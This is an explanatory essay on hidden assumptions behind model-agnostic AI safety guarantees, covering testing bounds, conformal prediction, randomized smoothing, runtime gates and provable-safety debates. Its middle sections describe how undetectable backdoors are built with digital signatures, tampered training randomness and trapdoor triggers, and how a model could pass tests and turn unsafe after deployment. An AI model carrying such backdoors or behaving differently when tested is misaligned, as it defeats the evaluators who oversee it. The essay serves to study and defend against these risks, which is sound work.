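# Hidden assumptions in AI safety guarantees that claim to assume nothing about the model

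## What does it mean for a guarantee to assume nothing about the model?

A model-agnostic guarantee is a proved statement about an AI system that holds for every model, as long as certain conditions on something other than the model are met. The model is the trained program, usually a neural network, that turns an input such as a photograph or a question into an output such as a label or an answer. Researchers want these guarantees because large networks are hard to analyse directly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wanted a theorem with no conditions on the network because it is unclear which conditions of good behaviour, if any, modern networks satisfy. These guarantees are also practical because developers often replace models, and a proof that places no conditions on the model does not have to be redone each time, although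 the measurements that go into it may have to be.

The guarantees share one form:

> If A holds, then for every model, the probability of a bad outcome is at most e.

Saying that a guarantee holds "for every model" removes the conditions on the model but leaves the other assumptions, A, unchanged. A still includes whatever the proof requires of the data, the attacker, the checker, the computing environment or life after deployment. Such a condition is a relocated assumption, meaning that the guarantee needs it in place of a condition on the model.

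Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove an unusually clean example of such a guarantee. An untrusted program, the generator, proposes actions for a machine. At each step, a gate computes a set of acceptable actions, lets the proposal through if it is in the set, and otherwise hands control to a fallback. Over T steps, the probability of a safety violation is at most α₁ + … + α_T + η, where α_t bounds the chance that the gate's set at step t contains an unacceptable action, and η is the remaining risk in the safety case for the whole design. With 100 steps at 0.01% each and η at 1%, the bound is 2%. It holds for every generator, including a malicious one that can see the true state of the world. But A requires that the generator can reach the machinery only through the gate, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system with another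 route. Someone also has to establish the α's and η.

### A test with no failures

The simplest guarantee of this form comes from ordinary testing. Suppose a company runs a system on 3,000 requests and sees no failures. If the trials are independent, the company can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

To derive this, let p be the true failure rate. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so the test excludes every p for which a clean run had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

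p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this is 0.0998%. For small p, a good approximation is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same zero-failure arithmetic to AI safety tests and credits its formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact number of clean trials required: 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that would have let an AI agent act unsupervised after ten approvals, and calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% after ten clean trials.

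Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the system is safe. That claim would require some prior opinion about how often systems like this one fail.

The model does not appear in the derivation, so the arithmetic would be the same whether the system was a neural network, a lookup table or a clerk. The derivation does use four other things.

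The test requests must come from the same distribution as the requests in use, or p will not be the failure rate in use. If 1% of real users ask for a kind of task that the test left out, and the system always fails at it, the real failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the bound. An attacker who finds one failing request and sends it repeatedly also changes the distribution. *Scan the Skill* points out a less obvious mismatch, which is that the trials measure the failure rate while a human reviews each action, but the operator wants to know the rate after the human review ends.

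Multiplying the trials' probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 300 requests in ten paraphrases each, and the system treats all paraphrases of the same request alike. Then there are only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%.

The failure detector must be correct. If it catches only a random half of the failures, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%. If it misses every failure of some type, it supports no bound on that type. Drug trials that report no side effects raise the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask first how thorough the detection methods were.

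Finally, the system must behave the same way after the test as it did during it. Running more trials can't show that it will, because all the trials happen before any later change in behavior.

Statisticians can weaken some of these conditions or replace them with others, but some assumptions remain. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) first assume that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed deployment distribution and that a correct function recognises failures. They then extend their method to cases where the test inputs come from a different distribution and where the failure detector is cheap but imperfect. The first extension handles known differences between the two distributions, and the second still needs some correct labels.

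Even when all four conditions hold, the result is easy to overinterpret because the failure rate is per use. If the rate is exactly 0.1%, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 uses.

A guarantee that holds for every model individually may also not cover a model chosen by testing several. Suppose a company has ten versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and ships the first one that gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, and with fifty versions it is 92%. Wan and colleagues get the same figures for a gate that tests proposed actions one at a time while the planner keeps retrying. The chance of shipping a bad model can therefore be far above 5% even though each bad model has at most a 5% chance of passing.

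### Vocabulary

Two trials are *independent* when the result of one gives no information about the other, as with successive tosses of a known coin. Data are *exchangeable*, a weaker condition, when shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable. Daily temperatures listed in order from January to July are not exchangeable, because they follow a seasonal trend. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a guarantee is based on and the data the system receives in use.

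A *distribution-free* guarantee doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but it usually still assumes that the data are exchangeable. The rule of three is an example, because requests can follow any distribution as long as it is the same in testing and in use.

*Black-box access* means that someone can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model, like a customer using a chatbot through a website. A *threat model* states what an attacker can know, see and change. For example, an attacker might know the whole network and be able to alter an image by a total distance of at most 0.5. The checker's access is separate from the attacker's, so a checker with black-box access may face an attacker who knows everything about the model.

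The remaining three terms concern what a guarantee promises. A *pointwise* guarantee holds for each input, for example that no small change to a given photograph alters its label. A *marginal* guarantee holds on average over inputs, for example that 90% of patients get a set of diagnoses that includes the right one. A *conditional* guarantee holds on average within a stated subgroup, so 90% of children would get such a set, and so would 90% of adults. A marginal guarantee can hold even if the method does poorly on a subgroup. If adults are 90% of the patients and the method succeeds for 95% of them, it can succeed for only 45% of the children and still reach 90% overall. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a conditional guarantee at every possible input is impossible in general without further assumptions.

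### Four families

A *robustness certificate* is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance, the certified radius, of a given input. Cohen and colleagues obtain one for any classifier by having it vote on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the voting classifier was provably accurate on 49% of test images under changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 1.0 could shift ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless but has a certificate at every input.

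*Conformal prediction* wraps a model so that it returns a set of answers instead of one. The method uses held-out examples, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold, and keeps every answer that clears it. It guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the correct answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This holds even for a bad model, but the sets are then large and in the worst case contain every possible answer.

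*Explanations backed by interactive proofs* borrow from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover with high probability, and soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses such a game to show that the parts of an input selected by a prover carry information about the input's class. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead lets a person question a large language model (LLM) and bounds the chance that the person ever accepts a false claim.

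*Bounds from testing and monitoring*, such as the 3,000-trial bound, are about how often a system fails. Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. A monitor, such as the gate of Wan and colleagues, watches a model's actions or outputs during use and raises an alarm or stops the model.

The word "probability" refers to different dice in these families. Cohen and colleagues' certifier adds the random noise itself. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the organiser of a conference checks one of a schedule's J requirements at random, so a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however clever its author. In both cases the checker rolls the dice and can make sure they are fair. In conformal prediction and in testing, the chance lies in which data happen to turn up, which the checker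 mostly does not control. This is why assumptions about data weigh so heavily in those two families. (Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantee has a foot in both camps: it has a game with an adversary, and it measures information over a data distribution.)

### Where the assumptions go

An assumption that leaves the model can end up in five places. The promise can also become weaker, which needs no assumption at all.

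| Place | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data in use relate to the earlier data as the theorem requires | Conformal prediction needs new cases exchangeable with the calibration set |
| Attacker | The attacker stays within the threat model | A robustness certificate covers only changes shorter than the certified radius |
| Checker | The detector, verifier or reviewer errs no more than the proof allows | Zhang and colleagues need a bound on the human's checking errors |
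| Computing environment | Software, hardware and access controls match their description in the proof | Wan and colleagues need a gate that the generator cannot bypass |
| Later behaviour | The system does not change after the check | The 3,000-trial bound says nothing about failures that begin after trial 3,000 |
| Meaning of the promise | Nothing, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds | At an average failure rate of 0.1%, the system could fail one user in a thousand every time |

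The computing environment is the easiest of these to forget because it looks like engineering rather than mathematics. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which is about limits on what AI agents can do, repeats an old point from software verification that a proof connects a system to a mathematical description but doesn't show that the description matches the world. Someone has to check separately that the host machine and the outside services behave as described.

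Most authors state their other assumptions openly. Cohen and colleagues write that "Theorem 1 assumes nothing about f", where f is the original classifier, and the theorem just above includes the limit on the size of the attacker's change. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, introduces its method as working "without any assumptions at all on the model" and mentions minimal assumptions about the data in the same sentence. Wäldchen and colleagues promise guarantees "even for complex agents such as neural networks" in their abstract and add "under reasonable assumptions" in their introduction. Zhang and colleagues bound false acceptance "whatever strategy the LLM uses", given error rates that each application must supply. *R-BED* states beside its formula that the trials must be independent and drawn from the operating distribution.

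Saying that a guarantee holds for any model is misleading if its other assumptions are left out. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, open by saying that conformal prediction gives any model a formal guarantee, then add that "it rests on one assumption", exchangeability. A summary that kept only the first statement would be false. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty, recommends caution when describing conformal guarantees to practitioners, since exchangeability often fails in practice. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that marginal coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups and may not hold under distribution shift. Cullen and colleagues, who are harsher about their own field, think the word "certified" suggests more security than the proofs provide, and that a deployer who trusts it may skip other protections.

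A guarantee can fall short because its theorem is wrong or because the theorem does not apply to the case at hand. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, distinguishes the two. Singh considers an attacker who stays dormant until a system has passed its safety test and then strikes, and proves that no change to the test alone can rule this out. The test's error guarantee remains true because it covers systems whose failure rate is high during the test, and this system's was not.

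## Can any useful guarantee do without assumptions?

Guarantees that need almost no assumptions are easy to write. A classifier that answers "don't know" to every input never gives a wrong answer, a certifier that never issues a certificate never issues a false one, and a prediction set that lists every possible answer always contains the right one. To get exactly 90% coverage, a method can return the full list with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise. This works for any model and any data, however the data shift, and needs only a fair source of random numbers and a complete list of answers. It even gives 90% coverage at each individual input, which methods with informative sets can't guarantee in general without further assumptions.

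Such guarantees are vacuous, meaning true but useless, because each controls one kind of error by giving up on the task. Researchers therefore also report how often a classifier abstains, how large its prediction sets are, or what share of inputs it can certify. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the aim for classifiers that may abstain as giving answers that withstand attack while rejecting as few inputs as possible.

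### Two models that pass the same tests

Unless tests cover every possible input, a strict guarantee based on them must either rest on an assumption or be vacuous. For any safe model, one could build an unsafe model that gives the same output on every test input but does something harmful on an untested one. A tester who sees only outputs gets the same results from both models, so any rule for judging models by those results must pass both or fail both. A rule that never passes an unsafe model must therefore fail every safe model too.

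Random tests help only if they have a fair chance of hitting the harmful inputs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how much they help when an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. The probability that an input is a trigger is at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, where δ > ε. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggers and other inputs. Triggers can be more common in use than in testing without anyone intending harm. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

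The tester draws m independent test inputs, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The reasoning is as follows:

1. One test input misses the triggers with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m miss them with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. When they all miss, the safe and unsafe models produce the same outputs, and the tester makes the same estimate for both.
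3. The true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so no single estimate is close to both. The two errors add up to at least δL, and their average is at least δL/2.

This gives (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, twice Srivastava's bound. Srivastava's proof loses the factor of two because it only counts whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

Suppose 1 test input in 10,000 is a trigger and the tester runs 1,000 tests. There is about a 90% chance that none of them includes a trigger. If half of the inputs in use are triggers (δ = 0.5) and L = 1, Srivastava's bound on the error is about 0.11. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger, the tester would need about 30,000 tests, by the rule of three.

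Most of this error comes from the mismatch between testing and use. If test inputs came from the same distribution as inputs in use, ε would equal δ, and with 1,000 tests the bound would be below 0.0001 for every value of δ. This assumption makes the bound over a thousand times smaller. A tester who won't assume this can run more tests, but the figure of 30,000 was right only for a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, and the tester doesn't know the rate. Choosing a number of tests amounts to assuming that no dangerous trigger is much rarer than some level.

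A cleverer tester would choose each input in light of the earlier results. To block this, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Every new query then has the same chance ε of hitting one, and m queries have a chance of at most mε. As long as the queries make up a negligible share of the inputs met in use, the bound on the error is

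(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the numbers above, this is only about 0.00002. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the unsafe model does little harm overall. The result shows that clever questioning doesn't improve the odds of finding a scattered trigger, but not that a large risk can survive such questioning.

Srivastava notes that all of these are worst-case results, and that they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

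### Triggers that only one party can find

Even a tester who chooses questions cleverly can miss a large risk if its triggers are common in use but infeasible for the tester to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to build such triggers with cryptography. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few unimportant digits, and then sells these changes to applicants.

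The backdoor relies on digital signatures. The company holds a secret key that produces signatures, and a matching public key lets anyone check them. The rigged classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the answer the company wants if the signature is valid, but the signature is almost always invalid, and then it gives the same answer as the original classifier. Since nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key, the bank can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Reading the code doesn't help the bank find one, although it might notice that the code checks signatures.

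This is a much stronger version of the two-model argument. The original classifier may be perfectly robust, while the rigged one misclassifies at least one nearby version of every input. If an efficient certifier can only query the classifier and it approves the original, it will almost always approve the rigged one too.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network, even from a tester who can read every weight. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The bank could demand a proof that the training ran correctly and still receive a rigged model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor for a restricted class of deep networks. No examination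 of the weights can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power.

These impossibility results also rest on assumptions. The signature backdoor requires one-way functions to exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoors hidden in the random numbers require certain problems to be hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). These assumptions are standard in cryptography but unproven. Bogdanov and colleagues don't need such an assumption to hide their backdoor, but they need one to show that nobody else can exploit it.

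Srivastava gives a related construction for a model that turns unsafe only in use. Each input is a pair (x, π), and it is a trigger if f(π) = x. Here f is a trapdoor function, a one-way function that the holder of a secret can reverse. If x and π are random strings of n bits, a random test hits a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3 in 10³⁹ for n = 128. Someone with the secret can compute the right π for any x, so every input in use can be a trigger.

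This result holds only if the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise, as Srivastava points out, the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. The values of f must also be hard to guess, which doesn't follow from f being one-way. RSA, a well-known trapdoor function, always maps 1 to 1, so the tester could try that pair. The signature backdoor is more robust because the tester can't trigger it even when the checking procedure is public.

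An attacker who can only poison the training data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples, which teach it the rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs representative, labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get, and has to assume that the attacker didn't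 tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

Two methods can also sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, but both replace assumptions about the model with assumptions about the task. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, much as Cohen and colleagues do for their certificates. The averaged classifier is robust to small changes even if the original is malicious. Proving that it is also accurate requires assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs, and a backdoor still works if it can change the input by much more than the noise does. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove all backdoors from a model using only black-box access, assuming that the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few wave-like patterns largely determine.

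### What access to the model's internals buys

A tester who can look inside the model may not need to stumble on a trigger. Srivastava analyses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to have set off a trigger. Suppose the probe flags a share α₁ of triggers and correctly ignores a share α₀ of other inputs. If a share p of the inputs in use are triggers, the probe will on average flag a share

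q = γp + (1 − α₀), where γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1.

The tester observes q and solves for p. If a probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. If that probe flags 14% of inputs, the estimated trigger rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8 = 5%. About 1,150 inputs from real use are enough to estimate p to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, γ falls to 0.2 and the number of inputs rises to about 18,400.

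The new assumption is that the tester knows how accurate the probe is on the triggers actually in the model. A developer might measure 90% accuracy on triggers it planted itself. But if the probe flags the real trigger only 10% of the time, the same rate as for ordinary inputs, it flags 10% of all inputs however common the trigger is, and the formula estimates a trigger rate of zero. The method also needs inputs from real use, which may not exist before release.

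Srivastava also claims a bound on the error in estimating total harm, but that part of the proof is wrong. Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers, each trigger causes harm of 1, other inputs cause none, and the probe is 90% accurate on both kinds of input. The formula for the average harm on triggers then gives about 0.09 instead of 1, however large the sample. The estimate of the trigger rate doesn't use this formula, so it is unaffected.

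### Provable safety

If a useful guarantee needs assumptions, its designers can at least state them precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that uses them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building AI systems that provably satisfy human-written requirements. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each output of the AI, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

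Checking outputs against a world model and a safety specification can give a model-agnostic guarantee, because the check applies regardless of which network proposed the output. The assumptions move from the network to the world model, which must allow for everything that can really happen, and the specification, which must rule out everything harmful.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can make these assumptions true for the most serious threats. The proof covers only the world model, which simplifies the physical world and needs accurate data about its starting conditions. Dickson's example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would still work if a transistor was defective.

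Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that the guarantees concern a model of the world. But Ammann argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is sound if the real temperature stays below 50. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a backup system when they diverge. Ammann adds that every safety strategy relies on some beliefs about the world, and sees it as an advantage that this one makes them explicit.

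I think the crux is whether a world model can be loose enough to be sound and still tight enough to be useful.

A model that overapproximates by allowing for almost anything is sound, but the verifier can then approve almost nothing. One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, replied to Ammann's essay that it was "risible" to claim that non-vacuous overapproximations are feasible. Ammann argues that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

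The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much a guarantee depends on the choice of specification. Dickson argues that nobody should expect provably safe machines. Ammann replies that proving a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating the whole body, only showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro proposes proving only that the machine makes nothing outside a biosafety board's list of permitted sequences. That is far easier to prove, but it offers no protection if the board lists a dangerous sequence by mistake.

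The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepts most of its specific points. But he expects AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make formal proof easier, and attackers to become much more powerful, which would make it more necessary. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who believes safety in an open world can't be proved, has suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers could then measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions.

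Since then, progress has been fastest on proofs. Tegmark (2025) reported in a November talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that AI could write formally verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. But a person still writes the specification in the workflow Tegmark describes, and Goldhaber and Omohundro, in an essay also called *Provably Safe AI*, acknowledge that the tools need accurate specifications. This fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs sooner than with modelling and specification, where Dickson thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie.

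Dalrymple's own research programme, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* at the British research funding agency ARIA, has moved towards software. According to its web page, Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In May 2026 the programme narrowed its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity, and it has cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical equipment. ARIA says it made the change because frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected, and doesn't say that the world models proved too hard to build. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists the control of physical systems as a possible application, so Dickson's objection about the physical world remains largely untested there.

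## What does a robustness certificate assume about the attacker?

A robustness certificate only has to describe what an attacker can do to one input, whereas a world model has to allow for everything that could happen after an AI acts. The certificate's proof covers every attack that fits its description, so most of the debate about certificates is about whether real attacks fit.

The attacks use adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker who has the network can calculate how each colour value in a photograph affects the output, shift each value slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeat. The altered photograph often looks the same to a person. Cohen and colleagues point out that many proposed defences stopped the known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate avoids this cycle because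 it rules out every attack up to a given size, including those nobody has invented yet.

The size of a change is usually measured by Euclidean distance, written ℓ2. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value, after the values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. Another common choice is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. Images that are very close by either measure look alike, but so do some that are far apart.

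### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, replaces a classifier f with a vote. To certify an image x, a program does the following:

1. It makes 100 copies of x, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs f on each copy. The most common answer, A, is its guess at the winner.
2. It runs f on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many come out as A.
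3. From the count it calculates a number p such that, with 99.9% confidence, f returns A with probability at least p on a noisy copy.
4. If p is above ½, it reports A with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

A share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The copies in step 2 have to be new because testing a choice on the same data used to make it tends to inflate the result. The winning test score of the best of ten models is inflated in the same way.

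Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "dog". Then p is 0.90, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The vote will still be "dog" after any change shorter than 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and an attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The proof uses only the fact that f labels at least 90% of the original cloud "dog", so it must cover the function with this property that labels the least of the shifted cloud "dog". An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that this worst function splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It outputs "dog" on the side that the cloud is leaving and something else on the other.

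This reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud, and the attack moves the cloud |δ|/σ standard deviations towards it. The share of "dog" answers is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes for "dog". The share falls to one half when |δ| = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the radius. With more than two classes, a bound q on the runner-up's share gives the slightly more general formula R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), and setting q = 1 − p gives the simpler one back.

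The proof takes the worst case over all functions, so it holds for any architecture, even if f isn't a neural network. Since f could be that worst-case function, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

The certificate's usefulness still depends on the model. A network trained without noisy images tends to misclassify them, so p is low or the vote goes to the wrong class. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images, and newer methods often clean each copy with a denoising program first.

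The theorem describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, in exact arithmetic (rounding errors are a separate problem). A product would use a smaller vote, perhaps with 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within the certified radius and choose a change that brings the vote so close to a tie that the smaller vote abstains. The certificate still makes a wrong answer unlikely, but it doesn't prevent the abstention. That would matter for a spam filter that lets through whatever it can't classify.

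Sampling also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the zero-failure arithmetic used for ordinary tests gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer, and so can't be attacked, gets no larger radius.

### What fits inside the radius

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.42 of a grey level, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the most spread-out attack inside the radius changes about 26,700 values by one level each.

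Ordinary edits can easily exceed the radius. Brightening the whole photograph by one grey level is a change of length 1.5, more than twice the radius. Painting a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background is a change of length 8.7. Rotating the picture by a few degrees moves every edge in it, and recolouring can alter every pixel value. The classifier may well handle all of these changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover them. Researchers have adapted smoothing to some geometric changes, such as rotations, but each resulting certificate covers only the family of changes it was built for.

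Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker limited in ℓ∞ can move every value by up to ε, a change with a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.64/√150,528, which is the same 0.42 of a grey level.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that changing the kind of noise can't help much if the noise is drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their worst-case classifier depends only on the sum of all the values. An attacker who adds ε to each value shifts the sum by εd, while independent noise typically moves it by only σ√d because most of the noise cancels out. The attacker's shift therefore matches the noise once ε is around σ/√d. Under their bound,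 with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, no such noise can certify more than 0.73 of a grey level on a 224 by 224 image.

Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues note, which offsets part of the loss, but not enough for large ℓ∞ changes. Covering changes of up to 8 grey levels per value, a common target for small images, would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 at this size. With 100,000 copies, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

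The limit applies to certificates that use only the vote shares. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method called double sampling as a possible way around the limit, but found little work on fixing the problem compared with the theory about it.

### Certificates that use the architecture

Other methods calculate certificates from the network's weights. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input value and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights W and offsets b. If the ranges have centres μ and half-widths r, the new centres are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. If the lowest possible score for the predicted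 class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the starting ranges can alter the prediction.

These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both carry the same input, which can vary by ±0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the rule gives ±0.2 because it doesn't account for the two neurons moving together. The excess builds up over many layers, so developers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow. Exact methods avoid the excess and determine whether an attack exists, but in 2019 none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

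A Lipschitz certificate uses a number K such that moving the input by a distance t moves the network's output by at most Kt. For a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of a score f(x), the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the corresponding limits for the individual layers gives a valid K, but often one too large to be useful. For example, if each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is K = 1,024.

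*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network in which no layer can increase distances, so K is 1. The network uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. It leaves out attention, the central component of most large language models, because nobody has a straightforward way to limit attention's K. Proofs of this kind don't cover networks with other layers.

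Randomized smoothing is closely related, but its smoothness comes from the noise, whereas Hu and colleagues have to design it into the layers. Later researchers showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz limit of 1/σ for any f. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

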